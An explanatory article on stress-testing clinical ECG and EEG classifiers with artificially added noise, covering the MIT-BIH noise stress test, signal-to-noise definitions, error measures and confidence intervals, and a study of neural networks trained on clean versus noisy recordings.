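# Testing Clinical Signal Classifiers on Artificially Degraded Recordings

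## How a noisy test set is made and how errors are counted

Clinical signal classifiers are computer programs that look for signs of disease in electrical recordings of the body, chiefly of the heart and brain. Developers usually train and test them on clean data. But patients move, electrodes come loose and nearby equipment causes interference, so recordings made in practice are often of lower quality than those used to measure a program's published accuracy. One way to estimate the effect in advance is to take recordings with known diagnoses, degrade copies of them by a measured amount, and count the new errors the program makes. Engineers call this controlled degradation a corruption.

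### The recordings and the programs

An electrocardiogram (ECG) plots voltage at the skin against time. Each heartbeat produces a low P wave as the upper chambers of the heart activate, a tall, narrow QRS complex as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and a broader T wave as the ventricles recover. The standard hospital ECG lasts about ten seconds and uses ten electrodes to give twelve views of the heart, called leads, while a smartwatch typically gives one. *Computational Diagnostic Techniques for Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis* describes a small signal, typically 1 millivolt, with most of its content between 0.05 and 35 hertz (cycles per second). Several common disturbances fall in the same band. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's activity in a similar way, through electrodes on the scalp. Its voltages are smaller still, and it has no regular beat as a landmark.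 One of its main uses is detecting epileptic seizures.

A classifier first filters and rescales the recorded signal. A trained model, now usually a neural network, then computes a score, and the program raises an alarm if the score is above a fixed operating threshold. People choose this threshold, and the choice depends partly on how the harm of missing a disease compares with the harm of reporting one that is absent, as *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* points out. A lower threshold detects more patients who have the disease but also causes more false alarms.

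An anomaly detector learns what normal recordings look like and flags whatever departs from them, whereas an ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of every condition it should recognise. In one common design, the detector compresses each recording and then rebuilds it. Because it is trained only on normal signals, it tends to rebuild abnormal ones badly, and the size of the mismatch is used as the score. Anomaly detection suits conditions too rare to supply training examples, but noise also departs from normal, and the detector may be unable to distinguish it from a clinical abnormality.

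Many ECG programs label single heartbeats instead of whole recordings. The usual scheme has five classes and comes from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a standards body. *Multimodal ECG heartbeat classification method based on a convolutional neural network* lists the beat types in each:

- Normal (N), which is broader than its name, since it includes beats with a bundle branch block (a conduction fault) and some escape beats (late beats from a backup pacemaker site)
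- Supraventricular (S), mostly premature beats that start above the ventricles
- Ventricular (V), beats that start in the ventricles themselves
- Fusion (F), a blend of a ventricular and a normal beat
- Unclassifiable (Q), which also takes in beats from an artificial pacemaker

### Disturbances and their imitations

Baseline wander is a slow drift of the whole trace. Breathing causes much of it, at a frequency of 0.15 to 0.3 hertz and an amplitude of about 15% of the ECG's, according to *Computational Diagnostic Techniques for Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis*. Severe wander can distort the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave where doctors look for signs of a heart attack, and lead to a wrong diagnosis. Mains interference is a hum at 50 or 60 hertz, depending on the country. *Robustness of electrocardiogram signal quality indices* attributes it to power lines,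 poor grounding and loops in the cables. Muscle artifact is fast, irregular noise from muscles other than the heart. Electrode motion artifact occurs when an electrode shifts on the skin. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database* describes it as generally the most troublesome kind of noise, because it can look like an ectopic beat (one that starts in the wrong place in the heart) and simple filters do not easily remove it.

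The most realistic way to imitate these disturbances is to add real noise to a clean ECG. PhysioNet's archive holds three half-hour noise recordings from active volunteers, made with the electrodes placed where the heartbeat does not show. A tester scales a stretch of this noise and adds it to the ECG sample by sample. *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026) used this method for wander, muscle and electrode noise, and generated the mains hum artificially. *ARTA* (2026), a method for timing heartbeats from wearable devices, used only the electrode motion recording, on the grounds that its QRS-like spikes cause both missed beats and false detections. The drawback is that half an hour of each kind of noise, from a few volunteers, has to represent the noise in everyone's recordings.

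Testers can generate noise from a formula by drawing random numbers from a bell curve (Gaussian noise), or by adding a slow sine wave to imitate baseline wander from breathing and a fast one to imitate mains hum. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) tested a heartbeat classifier with only Gaussian noise and artificial baseline wander. Such noise is easy to control and reproduce, but Gaussian noise contains nothing shaped like a heartbeat, so a classifier that tolerates it may still fail when an electrode moves. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (2025) used both Gaussian and recorded noise, which seems safer.

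The stage at which noise is added also affects the result. In *DeepArrhythmia*, baseline wander had almost no effect because a filter in the first stage removes slow drift before the signal reaches the model. *TRACE* (2026) added a 0.2 hertz drift after preprocessing, deliberately bypassing the filter that would have removed it. Both are legitimate tests of baseline wander, but the first measures the whole program as a clinic would run it, while the second measures how much the diagnostic model relies on its filter. *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026), a study of seizure detectors, applies simulated equipment faults and noise to the recording as acquired, before the detector's own processing, which is the arrangement closest to real use.

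Some faults only remove information from the signal. A detached electrode leaves a channel flat, which testers imitate by setting that channel to zero. One electrode often feeds several channels, so Mohammadi and Zarei blank every channel that depends on the lost one. To imitate differences in equipment, a tester can pass the recording through a narrower filter, or convert it to a lower sampling rate and back, which erases every frequency above half the lower rate. The result may look clean but lack detail that the classifier relied on.

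In the last method, the tester computes which small change to the signal would harm the classifier most, rather than imitating a natural disturbance. *RobustSeiz* uses the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether a slight rise or fall in each sample of the recording would push the score in the wrong direction, then moves every sample that way by the same small fraction of the channel's standard deviation. This tests how close a decision is to the boundary between alarm and no alarm. Because the method takes only one step, the true worst case can be worse than the one it finds.

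### How much noise

Testers state the amount of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 log10(signal power / noise power)

Power is the average of the squared voltage. At 6 dB the signal has about four times the power of the noise, and so twice its amplitude. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −6 dB the noise has four times the power of the signal. For an ECG with a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.2 millivolts, the tester would scale the noise to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 millivolts respectively.

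*DeepArrhythmia* shows that corruption is barely perceptible at 24 dB, while Gaussian noise at 6 dB hides the P and T waves but leaves the QRS complex recognisable. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) bases the 10 dB level in its "clinically relevant" test on an earlier measurement of muscle noise, which averaged about 10 dB, or roughly 0.32 times the ECG's amplitude. It uses the same level for baseline wander and mains hum, although it had no comparable measurements for them.

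Where a study doesn't report the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, it can be calculated from the formula. The Gaussian noise in *TRACE* had a standard deviation 0.2 times the signal's, which gives a ratio of 14 dB. The drift in *TRACE* was stronger, at 3 dB. A worst-case change of 5% of the signal's standard deviation gives about 26 dB, which is fainter than the Gaussian noise that *DeepArrhythmia* calls barely perceptible.

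However, two tests at "6 dB" may not be equally hard. According to the manual for PhysioNet's *nst*, a program that mixes noise into ECGs, the average power of an ECG rises with heart rate, but a faster heart rate does not make individual beats easier to find. Plain noise power also gives slow drift more weight than its effect on beat detection justifies. The program therefore uses its own definition of signal-to-noise ratio, based on the height of the QRS complex. Decibel figures are safe to compare within one study and one kind of noise, but much less so across studies.

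### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 recordings, of which 50 are abnormal, and gets nine out of ten right in each group.

| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Five measures follow directly from the table:

- Sensitivity, the share of abnormal recordings that the classifier flags: 45/50 = 0.90
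- Specificity, the share of normal recordings that it leaves alone: 855/950 = 0.90
- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct: 45/140 = 0.32
- Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged recordings that really are normal: 855/860 = 0.99
- F1 score, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity: 2 × 0.32 × 0.90 / (0.32 + 0.90) = 0.47

Two alarms in three are false because the condition is rare, even though the classifier is right nine times out of ten. If 500 of the 1,000 recordings were abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, for a PPV of 0.90. A PPV from a test set with many sick patients is therefore a poor guide to the PPV in a screening programme where few people are ill. F1 has the same weakness because it is calculated partly from PPV. When there are several classes, as with heartbeats, researchers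 often report macro F1, the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, so a class with 20 beats counts as much as one with 20,000.

All five measures describe the classifier at one threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* states that an area of 1 means complete separation of sick and healthy, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The area also equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal recording scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Calculating it requires the scores themselves, not just the table.

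Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, it can hide a serious failure. Suppose noise lowers every score by the same amount. The order of the scores is unchanged, so AUROC stays the same. But with the threshold also unchanged, perhaps only 25 of the 50 abnormal recordings now cross it, along with 19 normal ones. Sensitivity has dropped from 0.90 to 0.50, while specificity has risen to 0.98 and F1 from 0.47 to 0.53. Anyone who looked only at AUROC and F1 would conclude that noise did no harm, even though half the abnormal recordings went undetected. This is a silent failure, because the only change on the ward is that alarms fall from 140 to 44. In the opposite case, called alarm flooding, noise raises the scores and false alarms multiply, which staff at least notice.

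The example is invented, but there is wider support for distrusting F1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures against two criteria, and F1 is the only one that meets neither. The paper does list AUROC as essential, along with a check that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the scores in each group. The plot would immediately show the shift in the example.

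### Few patients, wide margins

The sensitivity of 0.90 in the table rests on 50 recordings, not on 1,000, because the normal ones contribute nothing to it. A 95% confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty. The textbook version adds and subtracts a margin around the observed proportion, and it works badly for small samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that it is also erratic for larger ones: with a true proportion of 0.005 and 592 observations, the supposed 95% interval contains the truth only 79% of the time. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either the Wilson interval or a close relative, the Jeffreys interval. The Wilson formula, which NIST's *Confidence intervals* sets out in full, is

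( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p is the observed proportion, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

If a test set has only ten abnormal recordings of a rare condition and the classifier flags nine, the observed sensitivity is 0.90 and the Wilson interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98. The textbook interval would run from 0.71 to 1.09, although sensitivity cannot exceed 1. If the classifier flags all ten, the textbook interval has zero width, wrongly implying that the sensitivity is certain to be 1, whereas the Wilson interval has a lower limit of 0.72. If it flags 45 out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 0.79 to 0.96. The specificity in the same table is based on 950 normal recordings, and its interval runs from 0.88 to 0.92.

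The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but noisy test sets are easily enlarged by reusing the same recordings, which makes their cases less independent. The main test in *TrustFlow-ECG* has 4,000 ten-second windows from eight ECG records, with 20 windows per record for each combination of five artifact types and five noise levels. Using n = 4,000 in the formula would give a very narrow interval, even though the windows come from at most eight patients. Mohammadi and Zarei avoid this problem by resampling whole patients when they compute their intervals, which keeps each person's recordings together.

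### The same recordings, clean and corrupted

The basic test runs one classifier twice on the same patients with the same labels, first on the clean recordings and then on corrupted copies, and measures the change in performance, for instance in sensitivity. PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing* gives two reasons why ordinary noisy recordings are a poor substitute. In such recordings it is difficult or impossible to tell errors caused by noise from errors the program would have made on a clean signal of the same type, and no collection is large enough to include every combination of heartbeat and disturbance.

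Pairing also makes small samples more informative. Suppose the classifier flags 45 of 50 abnormal recordings when they are clean and 39 when they are noisy. The two Wilson intervals overlap (0.79 to 0.96, and 0.65 to 0.87), so if the clean and noisy recordings came from different patients, the drop might be due to chance. If they came from the same patients, we can see which results changed. Suppose the classifier missed six recordings that it had flagged when clean, and flagged none that it had previously missed. Chance is then a poor explanation, because if noise were as likely to help as to hurt, all six changes would be harmful only about once in 64 trials.

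The comparison is valid only if nothing but the noise changes. *TRACE* sets its thresholds on clean validation data and keeps them fixed under every corruption, so no model benefits from adjustments that a hospital could not make for each noisy recording. PhysioNet advises testers to choose clean records that the program already analyses with few or no errors, so that later errors can be attributed to the noise. Mohammadi and Zarei warn that a program that performs badly on clean data has little room to get worse, so its small decline under noise is a floor effect rather than a sign of robustness.

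According to PhysioNet, the two main criticisms of the method are that the added noise may differ from noise in the clinic and that not all real noise is additive. It calls both "formally irrefutable" but replies that most troublesome noise is additive. That is a reasonable defence for muscle noise and drift, but not for a detached electrode or an amplifier at the limit of its range, which testers have to imitate separately.

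An artificially corrupted ECG keeps the label of its clean original, so the right answer remains known even when the noise has made the trace unreadable. By contrast, the *VitalDB Arrhythmia Database*, a collection of ECGs from patients during surgery, has an unclassifiable category for beats with a narrow QRS complex whose P or T wave is obscured by natural noise. A test with added noise would count any answer other than the original class as an error on such a beat, although a careful cardiologist might decline to classify it.

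## The MIT-BIH noise stress test: recorded noise added to two clean ECGs

By the early 1980s, computer programs were detecting dangerous heart rhythms in coronary care units and analysing day-long recordings from portable monitors. Noise often made the programs report heartbeats that had not happened. In 1984 George Moody, Warren Muldrow and Roger Mark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a way to measure this problem in *A noise stress test for arrhythmia detectors* (an arrhythmia is an abnormal heart rhythm). Researchers still use their recordings, which now form PhysioNet's MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database (BIH stands for Beth Israel Hospital in Boston).

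In the master's thesis *CALVIN*, Muldrow (1987) explains that the existing ECG collections had too little noise, and too little variety of it, to test a program rigorously. This was especially true of the American Heart Association (AHA) collection, so a developer who tested only on that would misjudge how a program would perform on a ward. Developers also needed a test they could repeat exactly, to see whether a change to the program had helped.

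### Recording noise without a heartbeat

Muldrow's team considered three sources of noise. Simulated noise is convenient but may not resemble real noise. Heartbeats can be filtered out of a noisy ECG, but they are hard to remove completely. The team chose the third option, recording from parts of the body where the heart's signal doesn't show, as the best compromise between realism and convenience.

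Volunteers wore a Holter recorder, a portable device for long ECG recordings, with electrodes on their arms and thighs. The researchers checked on a scanner that no heartbeat was visible. The volunteers then exercised vigorously and deliberately moved the electrodes. This produced about 25 hours of two-channel noise, which the researchers sorted by eye into baseline wander, electrode motion and muscle artifact. They picked clear examples of each and joined them in random order into three continuous recordings, matching the slopes at the joins to avoid artificial jumps.

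The recordings are therefore a selection of noisy moments, some of them deliberately caused, and can't be used to estimate how often such noise occurs in an ordinary day. The three types of noise also overlap. The team found hardly any electrode motion or muscle noise without slow drift underneath, and accepted the mixture. According to PhysioNet, the electrode motion recording contains significant amounts of both baseline wander and muscle noise.

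### Twelve ready-made noisy ECGs

The database also includes twelve half-hour ECGs with noise already added. Moody used the mixing program *nst* to make them from two clean recordings, numbers 118 and 119 in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. Each clean recording has six noisy versions, with signal-to-noise ratios of 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 and −6 dB. The added noise is always the electrode motion recording.

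The first five minutes of each ECG are clean, which gives the program under test time to learn what the patient's normal beats look like. Two minutes of noise follow, then two clean minutes, and so on to the end. After the learning period there are about 13 noisy minutes and 12 clean ones. The clean stretches show how quickly a program recovers. Whenever the noise starts or stops, *nst* shifts the trace up or down to prevent a sudden step, which a program might detect as a heartbeat. *nst* also copies the beat labels from the clean original.

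The twelve recordings come from only two patients, each appearing six times, so they provide less evidence than recordings from twelve patients would. *Noise stress test* (Moody, 1983), the source code of *nst*, reads the noise from its beginning and in step with the ECG, so all twelve recordings should contain the same 13 minutes of noise at different strengths. A program that happens to handle one difficult burst of noise well will get credit for it up to twelve times.

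The noise is also equally strong, relative to the heartbeat, in both channels of each ECG. When a single electrode moves on a real patient, one channel may stay readable, and some programs use this. ARISTOTLE, a heartbeat detector developed at MIT, analysed whichever channel was less noisy. Such a program has no cleaner channel to choose in the ready-made recordings. PhysioNet recommends that tests of multichannel programs include recordings with unequal noise, which *nst* can produce if the tester edits the file that controls the timing and strength of the noise.

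Testers can avoid most of these limits by making their own noisy ECGs. *An Analysis of the Effects of Noisy Electrocardiogram Signal on Heartbeat Detection Performance*, for example, added noise to all 48 recordings in the Arrhythmia Database. *End-to-End Premature Ventricular Contraction Detection Using Deep Neural Networks* used every noise level in the ready-made set and notes that some earlier work did not.

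### What a decibel means in this test

To find the height of the QRS complex, on which it bases signal size, *nst* measures the distance from the lowest to the highest point within 50 milliseconds of each of the first 300 normal beats. It then discards the largest and smallest 5% and averages the rest. If the result is H, the signal power is

S = H²/8

The formula gives the power of a sine wave of the same height as the QRS complex. A QRS complex is not a sine wave, but according to the manual the formula is close enough.

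For the noise, *nst* divides the first 300 seconds of the noise recording into one-second pieces. In each piece it calculates the root-mean-square (RMS) distance of the trace from that piece's own average. It again discards the extreme 5% at either end, averages the rest and squares the result to get the noise power N. To reach a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, it multiplies the noise by a gain a that satisfies

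SNR = 10 log10( S / (a²N) )

Many other studies use the mean squared voltage of the whole ECG as the signal power. Most of a heartbeat's duration is nearly flat, so this gives a smaller value than the QRS height does. Take an ECG with QRS complexes 1 millivolt high and an overall RMS amplitude of 0.2 millivolts. The two definitions lead to different amounts of noise at the same stated level:

| Stated SNR | Noise added under the *nst* definition (mV, RMS) | Noise added under the whole-signal definition (mV, RMS) |
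|---|---|---|
| 24 dB | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 12 dB | 0.089 | 0.050 |
| 6 dB | 0.177 | 0.100 |
| 0 dB | 0.354 | 0.200 |
| −6 dB | 0.705 | 0.399 |

For this ECG, *nst* adds nearly 1.8 times as much noise, a difference of about 5 dB. A program that works at "6 dB" in an *nst* test is therefore handling noise that would be labeled 1 dB in another study.

Slow drift widens the gap because *nst* subtracts the average of each one-second piece, and a drift that takes five seconds to rise and fall changes only a little in that time. *nst* therefore measures the drift at about a third of its real amplitude and adds about three times as much to reach a given noise level. Giving drift less weight suits a test of beat detection, but drift may matter a great deal to a program that measures the ST segment.

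The first edition of the database calculated signal-to-noise ratios differently, and PhysioNet acknowledges that the method did not match the accompanying notes either. Under the current definition, the first edition's least noisy version of recording 118 had ratios of 19.8 dB in one channel and 14.4 dB in the other, and the noisiest version had ratios of 4.2 and −1.2 dB. PhysioNet now advises using the second edition except to repeat an old experiment.

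### Two early programs and a group of experts

Muldrow used the test to compare ARISTOTLE with BAM, a bedside monitoring program from Beth Israel Hospital. Both analysed a single AHA recording, with noise added in four-minute bursts separated by one clean minute. Muldrow's scale for the noise level is the gain divided by the height of the QRS complex, which ignores the strength of the original noise recording. In the first channel, the electrode motion recording was about 3.5 times as strong as the muscle noise recording, so a level of 1.0 adds much stronger noise for electrode motion than for muscle noise.

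Which program did better depended on the type of noise. With electrode motion, ARISTOTLE did better on three of the four measures: the share of its detected beats that were real, and both sensitivity and positive predictive value for premature ventricular contractions (PVCs, early beats that start in the ventricles). However, it missed more heartbeats. It seems to have stopped detecting anything during some of the noisiest stretches, which reduced both its false and true detections. With muscle noise, the two programs found about the same share of heartbeats, and BAM did better on the other three measures. Muldrow suspected that BAM's filter was better at removing high frequencies.

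Which program is better under electrode motion depends on where it is used. Muldrow argues that extra false detections are acceptable in a portable monitor if it misses fewer beats. In a coronary care unit, frequent false alarms would make staff lose confidence in the monitor and respond more slowly to real alarms.

People experienced in reading noisy ECGs, including a cardiologist, researchers and system developers, also read the same AHA recording for comparison with ARISTOTLE. At an electrode motion level of 0.4, ARISTOTLE detected only 30% of the PVCs. The experts' sensitivity did not fall below 90% until the level reached 0.9. Evidently the trace still contained enough information to detect most PVCs at 0.4, and the program was failing to use it.

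Muldrow removed most of the shape of the heartbeats to find out what information the experts were using. The experts saw only ARISTOTLE's labels and a row of spikes showing the time, direction and height of each detected event. They were given 30 seconds of clean signal with correct labels, then corrected the labels in the next 90 seconds, which contained a minute of electrode motion noise. Their corrections raised the positive predictive value for PVCs from 34% to 95%. The experts had learned the patient's rhythm from the clean stretch and could work out from the timing which events were likely to be real. Muldrow then wrote CALVIN, a program that applied similar rules to ARISTOTLE's output, and reported a significant improvement on eight noisy AHA recordings.

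These experiments used few recordings, and the programs are long obsolete. But the experiments gave a good reason to test people on the same corrupted signals, because the right interpretation of a program's errors at a given noise level depends on whether experts can still read the trace.

### The objections and the reply

Adding noise also lets testers repeat the test at many noise levels. According to PhysioNet, the most useful result is usually the lowest signal-to-noise ratio at which performance is still acceptable. A clinic could compare that ratio with the ratio in its own recordings, if both were measured the same way.

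The added noise may differ from the noise in clinical recordings. PhysioNet points out that the team used standard electrodes and recorders for portable ECGs. The noise came from the arms and thighs, where muscles might produce different noise from those in the chest, but PhysioNet reports that comparisons of the signals and their frequency content revealed no apparent difference. It gives no figures for these comparisons, and Muldrow was more cautious, acknowledging that one can't be sure noise recorded this way matches what occurs in a clinic. The equipment is also some forty years old, and a modern watch with dry metal contacts may pick up quite different disturbances.

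The other objection is that not all noise is additive. Some disturbances change the heart signal itself instead of adding a voltage to it. In the database's four recordings at 0 and −6 dB, the sum of heartbeat and noise sometimes exceeds the 12-bit range used to store the other eight, so PhysioNet saved these four in a format with a wider range. A recorder limited to the 12-bit range would have clipped the signal at those points, an effect that adding noise does not reproduce.

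The test files keep the full heartbeat signal, even where a recorder limited to the original range would have cut off the peaks and lost the signal beneath them. This makes the files easier to classify than recordings from such a device would have been.

### When noise and illness come together

PhysioNet also warns against excluding noisy stretches of a recording. Physical activity makes an ECG noisy, and it can also bring on ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle that can appear in the ECG as a shift of the ST segment. A tester who discards the noisy stretches will therefore discard many of the ischemic episodes too, and those that remain may not be typical.

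Suppose a set of recordings contains 20 episodes of ischemia, 12 of them during activity that makes the trace noisy. A detector finds all eight of the clean episodes and four of the noisy ones, so its true sensitivity is 12 out of 20, or 0.60. If the tester removes the noisy stretches first, only the eight clean episodes count, and the sensitivity appears to be 1.00.

Adding noise to clean recordings avoids this bias because nothing has to be discarded, but it also breaks the link between noise and illness. A real patient climbing stairs has a faster pulse, and perhaps an ischemic episode, at the same time as the noise. By default, *nst* switches the noise on and off every two minutes regardless of what the heart is doing. A tester could restore some of the link by editing the control file to place the noise where the heart rate rises. This only works if the clean recording includes such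 episodes, and clean recordings are the least likely to have been made during exertion.

### Noise from a particular device

*A method to extract realistic artifacts from electrocardiogram recordings for robust algorithm testing* (Galeotti and Scully, 2018) describes how to replace the old noise recordings with noise from the device under test. A healthy person wears the device normally. The method lines up the heartbeats, takes the median voltage at each point to get a typical beat, and subtracts this beat from the recording wherever a heartbeat occurs, which leaves an estimate of the noise. The method needs no special electrode positions and works for any lead.

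To check the method, they needed recordings with known noise, so they added the MIT-BIH electrode motion and muscle noise to simulated ECGs at signal-to-noise ratios from −6 to 20 dB. They then compared the noise they extracted with the noise they had added. The median error in noise power was below 10% in two frequency bands, 0.5 to 5 Hz and 5 to 25 Hz, which together contain much of the ECG.

The subtraction is harder with a real heart than with a simulated one, because real beats vary slightly with breathing and heart rate, and this variation would be left behind as apparent noise. A tester who used that noise would add faint traces of one person's heartbeat to another's ECG. The method presumably calls for healthy subjects because their beats are fairly uniform.

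*Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography* used a different technique, frequency separation, to isolate noise from a handheld ECG recorder. The noise matched the device but had very little variety, because it came from a single 30-second recording.

### What the standards require

The noise stress test became part of the formal rules for portable ECG monitors. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) set US labelling, performance and safety requirements for these devices in *Ambulatory electrocardiographs* (1998), known as EC38. According to PhysioNet, EC38 required manufacturers to report how their programs performed on the noisy recordings but set no minimum level of performance.

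A companion document, AAMI's EC57, *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement algorithms* (1998), explains how to run such tests. It states that it is "not a performance standard". It also says that the available databases lack a representative sample of the artifacts found in clinical recordings, and calls the results "uncertain indicators of performance in clinical settings". AAMI published the most recent edition in 2012 and reaffirmed it in 2020.

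*Medical electrical equipment* (2012), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard 60601-2-47 for portable monitors, requires manufacturers to test how well their monitors detect heartbeats and ventricular beats and measure heart rate. They must run these tests on all twelve noisy ECGs and on two larger databases, and report the results for each recording separately. A detected beat counts as correct if it falls within 150 milliseconds of the labelled one.

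Manufacturers must also report how long the program stopped analysing the signal and how many beats it missed during that time. These figures would reveal a program that, like ARISTOTLE, avoids false detections by stopping its analysis. The table of required statistics contains no pass marks, but separate clauses of the standard set minimum performance requirements for automatic analysis functions such as heart rate and the detection of ectopic beats.

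The standard excludes the first five minutes but counts everything after that, including the clean stretches, which makes programs look better at handling noise than they are. A program that finds every beat in the clean minutes and only 80% in the noisy ones would have a sensitivity of about 90%. Anyone who wants to measure the effect of noise has to calculate the figures for the noisy minutes separately.

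The standard applies only to systems that record and analyse the ECG continuously. It explicitly excludes intermittent event recorders, which seems to rule out a watch that takes a short ECG at the wearer's request. Most of its statistics for the noisy recordings concern single beats, so they are of little use to a developer whose program gives one answer for a whole recording, such as whether the patient has heart failure.

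The 2012 edition remains in force, but IEC is preparing a replacement, numbered 80601-2-86. The draft, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), combines diagnostic, monitoring and portable ECG equipment, including electrodes and cables, in a single standard.

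## Training on clean ECGs and testing on noisy copies

Engineers wrote the rules that ARISTOTLE and BAM followed. A neural network instead learns from examples, so it might misread a noisy ECG for two reasons. The noise may have hidden the signs of disease, or the signs may still be visible but the network was not trained on similar traces. More varied training can help only in the second case.

*Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological ECG noise* (Venton, Harris and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that separates the two. The team, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory and the University of Surrey, knew of no earlier study that directly addressed how well such networks tolerate noise.

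### Turning ECGs into pictures

The team took 2,678 twelve-lead ECGs from a public collection, each from a different person and between 8 and 138 seconds long. Of these, 976 showed atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting), 918 were normal and 784 showed ST depression (an ST segment below the baseline, which can indicate several conditions). The experiment used only lead II.

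The researchers filtered every ECG to remove as much natural noise as possible. They then used the MIT-BIH noise recordings to make four noisy copies of each: one with baseline wander, one with electrode motion, one with muscle artifact (which they call "motion artefact") and one with a mixture of all three. For each ECG, they picked a random signal-to-noise ratio between 5 and 10 dB.

They converted each ECG into two kinds of picture. A scalogram shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. An attractor plots the voltage against the voltage at earlier moments, which turns the repeating heartbeat into a loop. The areas the trace passes through most often are then shaded. The attractor captures the shape of the beats in detail but discards the heart rate.

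The team classified the pictures with ResNet-50, a network already trained to recognise everyday photographs. They replaced its final layer and trained only the new one. They did this five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the patients for testing. They divided the patients the same way for every kind of noise, so no network was tested on a noisy copy of an ECG it had trained on.

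### The crossed design

The team trained some networks on clean ECGs and others on noisy ones, then tested them on both. Write F(clean → noisy) for the F1 score of a network trained on clean ECGs and tested on noisy ones. The total loss when this network meets noise then splits into two parts:

F(clean → clean) − F(clean → noisy) = [F(clean → clean) − F(noisy → noisy)] + [F(noisy → noisy) − F(clean → noisy)]

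The first bracket is the loss that remains when the network has trained on the same kind of noise. It estimates how much useful information the noise destroyed. The second bracket is the loss that training on noise removes, so it measures the effect of the network's unfamiliarity with the noise.

The table gives the macro F1 scores, averaged over the five rounds. Random guessing among three classes of similar size would score about 0.33.

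| Test ECGs | Attractor, trained on clean | Attractor, trained on same noise | Scalogram, trained on clean | Scalogram, trained on same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | – | 0.79 | – |
| Baseline wander | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Electrode motion | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Muscle artifact | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

When the training and test noise matched, the paper reports a performance loss of less than 0.05 for both kinds of picture. A network trained on clean ECGs lost up to 0.18. With all three noises mixed, the attractor network lost 0.17, of which 0.05 came from lost information and 0.12 from unfamiliarity with the noise. The scalogram network lost 0.14, of which 0.02 came from lost information and 0.12 from unfamiliarity, so training on matching noise would have avoided most of the loss in both networks.

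The networks trained on clean and noisy ECGs differed only in their final layer, so they extracted the same features from each picture. Those features still contained most of what was needed to classify the noisy ECGs, but the final layer trained on clean ones combined them wrongly. Retraining the whole network might recover more, so 0.05 and 0.02 are estimates for this method rather than a measure of what noise does to an ECG. The matched scores, however, may be slightly too high, because the training and test noise came from the same half-hour recordings. The team also chose ResNet-50 from four candidates, and its scores varied least between the clean and noisy sets.

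In *A Tiny Matched Filter-Based CNN for Inter-Patient ECG Classification and Arrhythmia Detection*, Farag (2023) found a similar pattern with a much smaller network that classifies single heartbeats. Farag added Gaussian noise with up to half the power of the signal (a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3 dB). F1 fell to 0.83 when the noise was in both the training and test sets, but to 0.60 when it was only in the test set. For a version that used the slope of the ECG instead of its voltage, F1 fell to 0.80 and 0.35, respectively. Taking the slope amplifies fast fluctuations, so it makes this kind of noise worse.

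### What training on noise costs

Venton and colleagues also tested the noise-trained networks on clean ECGs and again report a loss of less than 0.05. They recommend training on noisy ECGs if nobody knows how future recordings will be filtered, and on filtered ECGs if future recordings will all be filtered in the same way.

However, that small loss is relative to the noise-trained network's own score on noisy ECGs. With attractors, the network trained on the mixture scored 0.65 on the mixture and 0.60 on clean ECGs, where the network trained on clean ECGs scored 0.70. Compared with training on clean ECGs, training on the mixture therefore lowered F1 by 0.10 on clean ECGs and raised it by 0.12 on noisy ones. If F1 behaved like a simple average, training on the mixture would raise a clinic's overall score only if more than about 45% of its recordings were as noisy as the mixture.

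The original, mostly unfiltered ECGs were much cleaner than that. On these, the attractor network trained on clean ECGs scored 0.69 and the one trained on the mixture scored 0.60. A hospital with similar recordings would have done better with the network trained on clean ECGs, even though it looked more fragile in the noise test.

Training on filtered ECGs also carries a risk if the filter is later changed or removed. *A Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for ECG Myocardial Infarction Detection* describes several models trained on filtered ECGs to detect heart attacks. All the models got worse when the researchers ran the same test set without the filter. One of them, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), lost 0.12 in positive predictive value for heart attacks.

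### Unequal amounts of noise

The single noises were not added in equal amounts, which may partly explain why baseline wander appears nearly harmless and electrode motion appears the worst of them. For each ECG, the team calculated a scaling factor from the mixture alone, then applied it to each single noise. The range of 5 to 10 dB therefore describes the mixture, and the single noises were generally milder.

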